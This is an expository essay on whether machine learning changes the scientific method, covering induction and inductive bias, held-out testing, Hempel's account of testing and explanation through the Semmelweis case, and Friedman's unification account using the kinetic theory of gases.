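# Machine learning and the scientific method: hypothesis testing, explanation and unification

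## The ideas the debate uses

The scientific method is the set of activities by which scientists reach their results. They observe and experiment, reason from what they find, build models, and form and test hypotheses. Philosophers have long argued over which of these activities matter most, and many have held that science explains events by bringing them under general laws. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers fit a mathematical function to data instead of writing rules by hand. Scientists now use it to forecast the weather, work out the shapes of proteins and predict what people will choose. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that such systems often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that science has traditionally favoured. This raises the question of whether science has changed its method, or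 only its tools, if a program predicts a phenomenon well and nobody can state a law behind it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* leaves open whether science has a single method. Someone who believes it does can treat AI as one more instrument, like the telescope, while a pluralist can add AI to an already long list of methods. The entry also distinguishes the aims scientists may have, such as knowledge, prediction and control, from the methods they use to achieve them.

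The claim that science has changed could mean at least four things. Scientists might find their hypotheses differently, for instance by having a program search for formulas. They might test hypotheses differently. They might accept a new kind of explanation. Or they might settle for reliable forecasts where they once wanted to understand. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a laboratory that gets its candidate drugs from a program but runs the same clinical trials as before may have changed only how it finds hypotheses.

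Andrews (2023), in *The Devil in the Data*, uses the term "disruption claim" for the bolder view that machine learning will radically change what kinds of knowledge science can produce. Andrews traces this view to the claim that machine learning works without theory and is therefore fundamentally different from older kinds of modelling, and rejects both. Whether Andrews is right depends on what happens when a program learns from data, which takes a few definitions to explain.

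### Reasoning, laws and explanation

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if every shop in town closes on Sundays and today is Sunday, the town's bakery is closed. Induction is reasoning from observed instances to a general claim or prediction that they do not guarantee, such as inferring that the bakery's next loaf will be nourishing because its bread always has been.

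A law of nature is a regularity that holds generally and not by accident. Objects in free fall near the ground accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and this is lawlike. If everyone in a certain room is seated, that is true but not a law. It is hard to say exactly what separates laws from accidental truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two true statements, that all gold spheres are less than a mile across and that all uranium spheres are. Only the uranium statement looks like a law, because a uranium sphere that large would exceed its critical mass. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that laws are the generalisations in whichever true system of statements best combines simplicity with strength. Critics reply that this makes laws depend on human interests, because simplicity does, and that laws should be independent of them.

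A prediction is a claim about something not yet observed, and an explanation answers a "why" question. A commuter who has noticed that the 8:10 train runs late in wet weather can predict tomorrow's delay from the forecast without knowing the explanation, which might be that drivers brake earlier on slippery rails. Some philosophers have closely linked the two. Carl Hempel, for example, thought that a good explanation of an event could have been used to predict it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that machine learning has traditionally separated prediction from explanation.

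David Hume set out the problem of induction in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument with Hume's example of bread. Inferring that the next loaf will nourish us because past loaves did assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove that assumption, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it. Hume concluded that custom, or habit, leads people to expect heat when they see flame. He was asking what justifies such inferences, not denying that people make them or that they tend to work. The question applies to programs as much as to people. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, lists the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, known as the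 uniformity of nature, among the basic assumptions of every machine-learning system.

Partly because induction does not guarantee true conclusions, twentieth-century philosophers of science focused mostly on how hypotheses are tested. They distinguished discovery, how someone arrives at a hypothesis, from justification, the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream and still have excellent evidence for it. Karl Popper held that how people get ideas is a question for psychology, and that logic applies only once there is something to test. In the hypothetico-deductive method, the standard account of such tests, a scientist deduces observable consequences from the hypothesis and auxiliary assumptions, then checks whether they occur.

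The distinction has had many critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes a revival of interest in discovery from the 1970s onward, when philosophers argued that finding a hypothesis is itself a process of reasoning that can be done well or badly. Working scientists also don't keep the two activities neatly apart. The distinction still holds, though, as one between two questions we can ask about a result, and it matters a good deal for programs whose workings nobody can follow.

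### Fitting five measurements

In supervised learning, a programmer fits a function to examples for which the right answer is already known. Suppose someone hangs six weights from a spring, one after another, and measures how far it stretches each time. They use five of the measurements for training and hold back the sixth, at 600 grams, until the end.

The programmer first chooses a family of functions, here straight lines of the form stretch = a + b × weight, with the weight in hundreds of grams. The programmer then chooses a measure of error, called the loss. A common one squares the difference between each predicted and measured stretch and adds up the squares. Training means adjusting a and b to make the loss small. With a at 0 and b at 1, the loss is 55.14. Raising b to 1.5 reduces it to 13.89, and at b = 2 it is 0.14, the lowest any straight line can reach. The formula with a = 0 and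 b = 2 filled in is a trained model.

A more flexible family contains curves with terms up to the fourth power of the weight. Such a curve has five adjustable numbers, one for each measurement, so it can pass through all five points exactly.

| Weight (g) | Measured stretch (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Wiggly curve (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
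| 400 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 600 (held out) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 6.4 |

The curve fits the training data perfectly, unlike the line, but it misses the held-out point by 5.7 cm, compared with 0.1 cm for the line. The curve also predicts that the spring stretches less under 600 grams than under 400. It bends to follow the small errors in the five measurements. This is called overfitting, and the training loss does not reveal it.

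The held-out point rules out this particular curve, but other curves still fit. One with terms up to the fifth power passes through all six points exactly, and at 700 grams it gives 24.4 cm where the line gives 14.0. A seventh measurement would presumably rule out that curve too, but however many points there are, infinitely many functions fit them all and give different values for the next. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same observation about induction in general: past experience always contains several patterns, and they continue in different ways.

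### Inductive bias

The choice of the line must therefore depend on something other than fit, usually called inductive bias. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into a learning method that make it choose some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method can do without an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Three mornings allow eight possible histories. Any rule for guessing is right every time in exactly one history and wrong every time in exactly one other. It makes one wrong guess in three of the histories and two wrong guesses in the remaining three. Averaged over all eight, every rule does as well as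 tossing a coin.

The computer scientist David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats every history as equally likely, which amounts to assuming a world where nothing can be learned, and that Wolpert doesn't justify the assumption. They defend a weaker conclusion, that no method using data alone succeeds in every situation where some other method would. They add that with most standard methods, the user also supplies a set of candidate functions, such as the straight lines above, and one can prove that a method does well relative to that set. This seems right, but it leaves Hume's question mostly unanswered, since someone still has to explain why straight lines were a reasonable choice for springs.

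*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) offers a partial reply based on experience. It points out that the data sets people care about are highly compressible, meaning that a short description captures much of what is in them, whereas almost all of the data in Wolpert's average have no such description. A method that prefers simple functions can therefore succeed on a wide range of problems. Hume's objection still applies, because the claim that such data sets are compressible is itself a generalisation from past cases, so it explains why the methods work but does not prove that they will keep working.

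Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes "soft" biases, which allow every function in a large family but favour the simpler ones. In the spring example, the programmer would permit high powers of the weight and add a penalty to the loss that grows with the power. If the penalty is steep enough, bending the line to remove the last 0.14 of error would add more than 0.14 in penalty, so training ends close to the straight line. Wilson compared three kinds of function on three problems: curves with terms up to the second power, curves with terms up to the fifteenth, and curves with terms up to the fifteenth and such a penalty. The penalised curves did as well as or better than the others at every size of data set.

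Scientists who use ordinary statistics have biases too. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a Bayesian statistician states a bias openly, as a prior probability for each hypothesis, while a frequentist introduces one by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. This supports Andrews's argument, made in *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025) about the supposed absence of theory, that any formal method of induction needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started. For example, somebody decided to measure weight and not the colour of the spring. A program can predict without anyone stating a law, but it still needs assumptions. Those assumptions need not amount to a theory of springs, since a general preference for simple functions would have worked equally well for rents or rainfall.

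### Neural networks and opacity

A neural network is a much larger function of the same sort, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Training follows the steps used for the spring. A program computes the loss, works out how much each weight contributed to it, changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. A language model is a neural network trained on text, typically to predict the next word. An agent is a language model connected to search engines, software or laboratory equipment so that it can plan and carry out many steps toward a goal.

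Large networks often don't overfit the way the wiggly curve does, even when they have more weights than training examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes double descent, in which a network's error on new cases falls as the network grows, then rises as overfitting sets in, and then may fall again once the network is well past the size needed to fit its training data perfectly. Wilson argues that soft biases toward simple solutions explain this too, and that simple linear models show the same behaviour.

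Networks lack the readability of the line. The number 2 in the spring formula means two centimetres of stretch for every hundred grams. A network may have billions of weights, and a single weight usually has no such meaning. Opacity is the difficulty of saying why a trained model gives the output it does. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the trained network rather than the training, which is transparent enough that students in a first course often have to program it themselves.

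*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that how much a network's opacity matters depends on whether the network is used for discovery or for justification. One of its examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians wondered whether a knot's geometric properties were connected to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, which made a connection likely. They then measured which geometric properties the network's accuracy depended on most, found three, and built a conjecture from them. A mathematical conjecture needs a proof, and the network has no part in the proof, so its opacity does no harm.

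Duede grants that the situation is different when the model's output is itself the finding, as with a diagnosis. The only support for the finding may then be the model's record on held-out cases, so the quality of those tests matters a great deal. Duede thinks such a record falls short of what most disciplines demand.

### Testing away from the training data

How informative a held-out test is depends on which case is held out. At 250 grams, in the middle of the training data, the line and the wiggly curve differ by less than a millimetre, so a measurement there would hardly tell them apart. At 600 grams they differ by 5.6 cm. At five kilograms the line predicts a stretch of a metre, but it may be useless there because the wire may have bent permanently out of shape. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in kind from the training data, as the five-kilogram weight does.

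Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ran both sorts of test on a network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital. They measured success by the probability that the network scores a random cancerous image higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

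Most researchers would call both results successful prediction. Philosophers often reserve that word for success on evidence that a theory was not built to fit, and use "accommodation" for success on evidence that it was. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the result on held-out slides from the first hospital is accommodation, because training had selected the network for the patterns those slides contain, even though it had not seen the images themselves. Correct answers at the second hospital are a mixture of prediction and accommodation, because the slides there show the same signs of cancer but are stained differently. To estimate the proportions, they measured how far each new image lay from its nearest training images in the network's internal coding, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The result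 was similar for a network with 650 million weights that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. On database entries created five years after its training data ended, its correct answers still lay close to that data, with a median distance of 0.17.

By the same argument, Einstein's prediction that the Sun would bend starlight might also count as accommodation, since the data available to him already contained gravitational patterns. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that general relativity also had to satisfy principles specific to physics that did not come from the data, such as the equivalence principle, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. The equivalence principle is an imperfect example, since it is based in large part on the observation that all bodies fall alike, but the contrast between generic and specific constraints doesn't depend on it. Nor does the practical lesson.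 A high score on held-out cases from the same source is good evidence about that source, but only a test on cases from elsewhere can show how far the pattern extends beyond it.

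## Hempel on testing and explanation: childbed fever in Vienna

A trained model can fail a test on slides from a second hospital in roughly the way a hypothesis can fail an experiment. Carl Hempel gave the best-known account of what such experiments can establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, his approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton, which began in 1955. *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his 1966 textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science*, builds the account on the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian-born physician who looked for the cause of childbed fever in Vienna between 1844 and 1848.

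### Two maternity wards

Semmelweis worked in the First Maternity Division of the Vienna General Hospital. Childbed fever, an often fatal illness that follows delivery, killed 260 of the division's 3,157 mothers in 1844, or 8.2 per cent. The Second Division took in almost as many women and lost 2.3 per cent. Medical students trained in the First Division and midwives in the Second. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, notes that the hospital separated the two groups only in October 1840 and that each division had previously taught both in equal numbers.

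Many physicians blamed "epidemic influences", vague atmospheric changes that supposedly spread over whole districts. Semmelweis asked how these could ravage one division for years and spare the other, and why the rest of the city had hardly any cases. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the First Division died less often than the division's average. The Second Division was more crowded than the First, partly because patients tried desperately to avoid the First, so crowding could not be the cause. Sinclair adds that 76 months of figures show no relation between crowding and deaths. In 1846 a commission blamed rough examinations by the students. The hospital halved the number of students and cut their examinations to a minimum, but after a brief dip the death rate rose higher than ever.

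Semmelweis tested two other ideas by experiment. The first was that terror weakened the women in the First Division, where a priest had to walk through five wards to reach the dying, preceded by an attendant ringing a bell. In the Second Division, he could go straight to the sickroom. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take a roundabout route in silence, but just as many women died. He also noticed that women in the First Division gave birth on their backs and those in the Second on their sides, so he had the First Division adopt the side position, which made no difference either.

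Early in 1847 a student's scalpel punctured the finger of Semmelweis's colleague Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died with the symptoms of childbed fever. Nobody yet knew the role of microorganisms in such infections, but Semmelweis concluded that "cadaveric matter" on the blade had poisoned Kolletschka's blood. He reasoned that he and the students must have been carrying the same matter on their hands, because they came to the women straight from the dissecting room after only a superficial wash. He then ordered the students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime before every examination, an order that the textbook *Inferring and Explaining* dates to May.

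| Year | Deaths in First Division (%) | Deaths in Second Division (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 1845 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 1846 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| 1848 | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The 1848 rates come from Sinclair's count of 45 deaths among 3,556 patients in the First Division and 43 among 3,219 in the Second. The Second Division's rate also halved between 1846 and 1848, so washing may not account for all of the ninefold fall in the First, but it could still account for much of it. The hypothesis also fitted older facts. Midwives did no dissections, and hospital staff rarely examined women who arrived with their babies already born. All the newborns who died of the fever had mothers who caught it during labour, when it could pass to the child through the shared bloodstream.

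### What a test can establish

Hempel calls an observable consequence of a hypothesis a test implication. If H stands for the hypothesis and I for the implication, the experiment with the priest has this form:

If H is true, then I is true.
I is false.
Therefore H is false.

This is a valid deduction. If terror was killing the women, removing the cause of terror should have saved some, and it didn't.

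In practice the first line nearly always depends on an auxiliary assumption. The lecture notes *Testing hypotheses (cont.)* use chlorinated lime as an example. The hypothesis that infectious matter causes the fever predicts fewer deaths only if chlorinated lime destroys infectious matter, which is the auxiliary assumption A. The first line then becomes "if H and A are true, then I is true", and a failed prediction shows only that H or A is false, or both. Semmelweis's students had been washing their hands before 1847, and women had kept dying. A critic could have offered this as a refutation of the cadaveric hypothesis. Semmelweis could have answered that ordinary washing doesn't remove the matter, and pointed to the foul smell that often stayed on the hands.

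The same gap exists in the tests that Semmelweis took as refutations. Silencing the priest's bell tests the terror hypothesis only if we assume that the women then stopped being terrified. They may have stayed terrified, since they knew the division's reputation well enough to beg for a place elsewhere. The experiment alone therefore didn't refute the hypothesis, though this doesn't make it plausible.

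Someone who wants to save a hypothesis can therefore always blame an auxiliary assumption. Hempel calls an assumption ad hoc if its only purpose is to protect a hypothesis from results that contradict it. The lecture notes give the example of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were once supposed to release. Metals gain weight when they burn, so some defenders of the theory claimed that phlogiston had negative weight. Hempel had no precise criterion for identifying ad hoc assumptions, but they generally yield no new test implications. By that standard, the reply about ordinary washing is acceptable, because it implies that a stronger wash should work.

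A successful test is even less conclusive than a failed one, because it is a fallacy to infer H from "if H then I" and the truth of I. Semmelweis, for example, at first held that cadaveric matter was essentially the only source of the fever. His prediction about chlorinated lime came true, and so did the hypothesis's implications about street births and newborns. Then he and his associates, after disinfecting their hands, examined a woman with a festering cervical cancer and went on to examine twelve other women after only routine washing. Eleven of the twelve died. Putrid matter from a living body could also cause the disease, so the original hypothesis was false even though it had passed every earlier test.

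Hempel still thinks successful tests give a hypothesis partial support, or confirmation, since it could have failed each of them. This is the hypothetico-deductive method, and despite its name, its last step is inductive.

The schema does little to help investigators choose between hypotheses that imply the same result. Suppose someone had proposed that the smell of the dissecting room caused the fever. Chlorinated lime presumably removed the smell too, so the fall in deaths would have supported that hypothesis equally. *Inferring and Explaining* treats the case as inference to the best explanation, in which investigators ask which hypothesis best explains all the evidence. Kolletschka's death would then be important evidence, because he died from a cut finger, which the smell hypothesis does not explain. However, this reading depends on a prior idea of what makes one explanation better than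 another.

### Why data do not come first

Hempel uses the Semmelweis case to argue against a view of science he calls narrow inductivism. On this view, an ideal scientist records all the facts without guessing which ones matter, sorts them without any hypothesis about how they are connected, infers general laws from them, and then tests those laws further.

The first stage, collecting all the facts, could never end, since the facts would include the shape of every grain of sand. Collecting only the relevant facts doesn't help unless one knows what they must be relevant to, and Hempel argues that a problem alone doesn't determine this. Semmelweis had the same problem throughout, but he had reason to collect data on disinfected hands only once he suspected that hands spread the disease. The problem doesn't determine how to sort the facts either. He could have classified the mothers by age,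 address, marital status or diet and learned nothing about who would fall ill.

This first argument applies to machine learning with little change. If the hospital's records had contained ages and addresses but nothing about who had come from an autopsy, no program could have found the connection, however large the data set. Hempel mentions social scientists who search the US census for a variable they need and find that nobody recorded it. The argument is weaker where people record a great deal for other purposes, because the data may include the decisive variable by luck. Even then, as with the spring, somebody has decided what to measure.

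Hempel's second argument is that there is no mechanical procedure for getting from data to the right hypothesis, like the one for multiplying whole numbers. His better reason is that theories usually contain concepts that don't appear in the description of the data. For example, physicists measured the spectra of gases and explained them with theories about electrons. He also says that if anyone had such a procedure, the cause of cancer would hardly still be unknown. This is a poor reason, because a perfectly good procedure might lack the data it needs.

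Hempel gives the example of the suction pump, which lifts water no higher than about 34 feet. Galileo's pupil Torricelli proposed that a sea of air presses on the well and pushes the water up the pipe, so that 34 feet of water balances the weight of the air. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support 34/14 feet of it, or a little under 30 inches. Torricelli found about 30 inches. Pascal then had his brother-in-law carry the apparatus up a mountain some 4,800 feet high, where there is less air overhead, and the column shortened by more than three inches. Hempel asks what rule could have produced the concept of a sea of air from the data on pumps alone.

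Hempel grants that a fixed rule can work in simple cases. Someone who has measured a copper rod at several temperatures can use one to draw a curve through the points, much as the programmer in the spring example fitted a line. But the rule works only because someone has already assumed that length depends on temperature alone. It fails for a gas in a cylinder with a movable lid, because the volume also depends on the pressure. Hempel thinks scientists need "happy guesses" for anything more ambitious. The phrase recalls the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell held that discovery begins with a "happy thought" for which nobody can give rules.

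This doesn't show that a program cannot introduce a new concept. Suppose someone connects three wires to a battery, one at a time, and measures currents of 3, 4 and 6 amperes. A second battery gives 6, 8 and 12 through the same wires. The data consist of the currents and labels for the wires and batteries. A program can follow a rule that assigns each object a number to account for measurements that vary from object to object. If the wires get 3, 4 and 6 and the batteries get 1 and 2, every current is the product of its wire's number and its battery's number. The program has introduced conductance and voltage, and the product is a form of Ohm's law. It can be tested, since a new wire that carries 5 amperes on the first battery should carry 10 on the second. BACON.4, an early discovery program, worked this way.

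A defender of Hempel could reply that the idea of a number attached to a wire has much less content than the idea of a sea of air. This is fair, but Torricelli built his idea by applying what people already knew about the weight and pressure of liquids to air. Hempel's argument concerns a rule that works only from the pump data, whereas a language model starts with the vocabulary of its training text, including that of hydrostatics. Experiments are needed to find out how well such models apply known concepts to new subjects, because the argument from new concepts cannot settle this in advance.

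*Discovery without a 'logic' would be a miracle* (2016) uses the difficulty Hempel describes to argue for the opposite conclusion. There are so many possible hypotheses with new variables that guesswork would almost certainly fail, yet scientists find good ones in very few tries. Unless this is a miracle, they must be using some method. The argument does establish that something narrows the choice, but this might be detailed knowledge of one field rather than a procedure that works in all of them. Hempel would have agreed, since he remarks that a complete novice will hardly make an important discovery.

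The surviving part of his argument is that no *general* rule leads from data to the right theory. The no-free-lunch theorems also suggest this, but they limit human investigators as much as programs. Hempel returned to discovery by computer in a 1985 paper, though his account of testing makes the question less important than it seems. Since he kept discovery apart from justification, he could hardly be stricter about a hypothesis from a program than about the ring structure of benzene, which the chemist Kekulé said he found while dozing by the fire.

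### Explanation by laws

Semmelweis wanted to know why the women were dying, and Hempel had a separate account of what it takes to answer such a question. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside, and the mercury sinks. When the heat gets through to the mercury, it expands too, by more than the glass, and so it rises. Laid out as an argument, the explanation looks like this:

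| Part of the argument | In the thermometer case |
|---|---|
| C₁, C₂, … (particular conditions) | The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury; someone puts it in hot water |
| L₁, L₂, … (general laws) | Glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury more than glass; glass conducts heat poorly |
| Therefore E (the event) | The mercury first drops, then rises |

This is deductive-nomological explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. First, E must follow deductively from the premises. Second, the premises must include general laws, and the deduction must depend on them. Third, the premises must be testable, at least in principle, by observation or experiment. Fourth, the premises must be true.

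The second condition rules out arguments such as "the mercury dropped and then rose, therefore it dropped", which are valid but explain nothing. Together with the third, it rules out the "vital force" that some biologists had used to explain living things, since they offered neither laws of its behaviour nor any way to test for it. Hempel and Oppenheim also required the premises to be true, even though no test proves a hypothesis. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation one year and stop being correct the next, when contrary evidence turned up. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct.

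Scientists can explain laws in the same way. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. For Hempel, understanding an event means seeing that it was to be expected given the laws and the circumstances. An explanation doesn't have to make anything feel familiar, since gravitation explains falling but is less familiar than falling.

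### Explanation by probabilities

Many scientific laws concern probabilities, and no particular event follows from them with certainty. Hempel's model for these cases is inductive-statistical explanation, which Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, sets out with Hempel's example of a patient named John Jones. Jones had a streptococcus infection and recovered quickly because he took penicillin. Write F for having the infection and taking penicillin, G for a quick recovery, and P(G | F) for the probability of G given F:

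P(G | F) = r, where r is close to 1
Jones is F.
Therefore, with probability r, Jones is G.

Unlike a deduction, this argument can fail when premises are added. Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin, and patients with such a strain have a probability of quick recovery close to 0. If Jones had one of these strains, then one set of true premises strongly supports his quick recovery and another counts just as strongly against it. Hempel responded with the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, if what we know places Jones in a narrower group within F, the probability of recovery in that group must also be r. So penicillin can explain his recovery until the laboratory identifies a resistant strain. Statistical explanation is therefore relative to what people know at the time, which is close to the result that Hempel and Oppenheim had been anxious to avoid in the deductive case.

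The model requires an explanation to make the outcome highly probable, which is awkward for Hempel's favourite example. Even in the terrible year of 1846, nearly nine out of ten mothers in the First Division survived, so contaminated hands cannot explain, in Hempel's sense, why any particular woman died. They can explain the division's high death rate, because with thousands of patients, each at raised risk, a high rate was close to certain.

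### Prediction without explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. An argument explains an event, such as a drop in the mercury, when someone already knows the event happened and then finds the premises. The same argument predicts the event when someone starts with the premises and derives it beforehand. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divides this into the claims that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defends the first and leaves the second open.

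Michael Scriven argued against the first claim using the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in untreated patients. Syphilis seems to explain a case of paresis, but only about a quarter of untreated patients get it, so the sensible prediction for any one of them is that they won't. Hempel answered that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning the Irish sweepstakes. Salmon thinks the example counts against the claim once the claim covers statistical explanations. Hempel's answer is consistent, but it would require doctors to stop saying that syphilis explains paresis and, by the same reasoning, that dirty hands explain a death from childbed fever.

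The second claim matters more for machine learning. Hempel gives an example from Galileo's *Dialogues*, in which a character has learned from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, and remarks that understanding why is worth far more than the information. In modern notation, a shot fired at speed v and angle θ travels a distance of v² sin 2θ / g without air resistance, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The sine is largest when 2θ is 90 degrees, which explains why the angle the gunners could already predict is best. The formula also implies that 40 and 50 degrees give equal ranges, a result Galileo derived and thought perhaps nobody had ever observed.

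Some predictions seem to need no law. A long record of tosses of a bent coin is a good basis for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain that share. Hempel notes that on some theories of statistics, though not others, the prediction relies on an unstated general assumption that could count as a statistical law, for instance that the tosses behave like random trials with stable chances. Programmers who trust a held-out score make a similar assumption. Weather models raise the harder question of whether a trained network itself contains anything that deserves to be called a law.

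Two counterexamples are more serious, because in them the laws are present and the prediction is perfect. Salmon credits the first to Sylvain Bromberger. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long, and this explains the shadow's length. But a surveyor can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's position. That argument satisfies all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but nobody thinks the shadow's length explains the pole's height.

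Hempel had an answer to some similar cases. Koplik spots, small white spots in the cheeks, reliably precede the other symptoms of measles but don't explain them. He suggested that we hesitate to call this an explanation because we doubt that the connection is strictly a law, since a local injection of a little virus might produce only the spots. This defence fails for the flagpole, where both deductions use the same law and nobody doubts it. The difference is that the pole causes the shadow. Hempel was unwilling to build causation into the model. He denied that all deductive-nomological explanations are causal, and did not even require the explaining conditions to come before the event. An accurate inference can therefore run from effect to cause, and its accuracy doesn't show which is the cause.

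In the second case, someone hexes table salt by waving a wand over it, then puts it in water, and it dissolves. The generalisation that all table salt hexed this way dissolves in water is true, and the deduction from it is valid, but the hex is irrelevant because all table salt dissolves in water. The problem is this irrelevant factor, not the direction of causation. A model trained only on hexed salt would be right about every held-out sample of hexed salt, so its score could not reveal that the hex was irrelevant. Someone would have to test salt without the hex to find that out.

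Semmelweis did the equivalent with the priest. Before 1847 the priest's bell was as good a guide as the students' hands to which division lost more mothers, and a program with records of both would have had no reason to prefer the hands. Semmelweis removed the bell and learned that it had no effect on the deaths, subject to the doubt about lingering terror. Salmon reports that various technical amendments can keep cases like the salt out of deductive-nomological explanation, but that the problem is worse in statistical explanation. For example, most colds clear up within a fortnight, so most colds that people treat with onion soup do too. Because the probability is high, a forecast of recovery will usually be right, but finding out whether the soup helped requires a comparison with the colds of people who went without it.

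## Friedman and Kitcher on unification: the behaviour of gases

Hempel thought an explanation lets people understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objected that expecting something is different from understanding it. Koplik spots, for example, let a doctor predict measles but don't explain it. Hempel's idea fits even worse when scientists explain a regularity, which Friedman thinks physicists do far more often than they explain single events. A regularity, such as water turning to steam when it gets hot enough, doesn't happen on a particular date. "Expecting" it can therefore only mean having grounds to believe it, but most people who ask why water boils already believe that it does.

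Hempel said little about understanding, because he considered it a psychological matter that varies from person to person. Friedman answers that a notion can be psychological without being subjective. Rational belief, for example, is psychological, but evidence that makes a belief rational for one person presumably makes it rational for everyone who has that evidence.

The physicist Percy Bridgman held that to explain something is to reduce it to familiar elements. Friedman rejects this, as Hempel had, and points out that many people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them. N. R. Hanson thought that standards of intelligibility change over history. A new theory starts as a "black box", used only for calculating. It becomes a "grey box" as its predictions succeed, and a "glass box" once it has connected separate areas of research and people treat it as a model of clarity.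 By that standard, a neural network with enough successes might one day count as intelligible. Friedman grants that such changes have occurred in the history of science, but he wants an account of explanation that doesn't depend on what people in a given period find natural.

### From molecules to Boyle's law

Friedman proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey Newton's laws of mechanics.

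Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant as long as the temperature does. To derive it, take a cubic box with sides of length L that contains N molecules of mass m. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed u bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu. It then crosses the box and returns, a distance of 2L, which takes 2L/u seconds. The average force it exerts on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time between hits, or mu²/L. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L², so each molecule contributes mu²/L³, which is mu²/V, where V is the volume of the box. Molecules move in three dimensions and favour none of them, so the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. Adding up all N molecules gives:

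PV = ⅓ × N × m × (average of v²)

The theory also assumes that absolute temperature is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy, ½mv². At a fixed temperature, the right-hand side is therefore constant, and so is PV. The derivation ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them, so real gases obey the law only approximately.

Friedman says that if this were all the theory did, it would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But other regularities follow from the same equation:

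- **Charles's law.** At constant pressure, a 10 per cent rise in absolute temperature increases the volume by 10 per cent.
- **Graham's law.** Two gases at the same temperature have the same average mv². An oxygen molecule is 16 times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, so hydrogen molecules move four times as fast, and hydrogen leaks through a tiny hole four times as fast.
- **Avogadro's law.** If two gases have the same temperature, pressure and volume, they must also have the same N, so equal volumes contain equal numbers of molecules.
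- **Heat capacities.** The energy of motion of the whole gas is 3/2 × PV. It follows that warming a standard amount of gas, one mole, by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, which is correct for helium and argon.

Nitrogen takes about 20.8 joules, because its two-atom molecules also rotate. Newtonian mechanics predicts that their vibrations should raise the figure further, and quantum theory later explained why they don't at room temperature. Friedman therefore says that the kinetic theory yields heat capacities only "within certain limits". The laws of mechanics also imply Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so physicists who accept mechanics no longer need to treat any of these regularities as brute facts.

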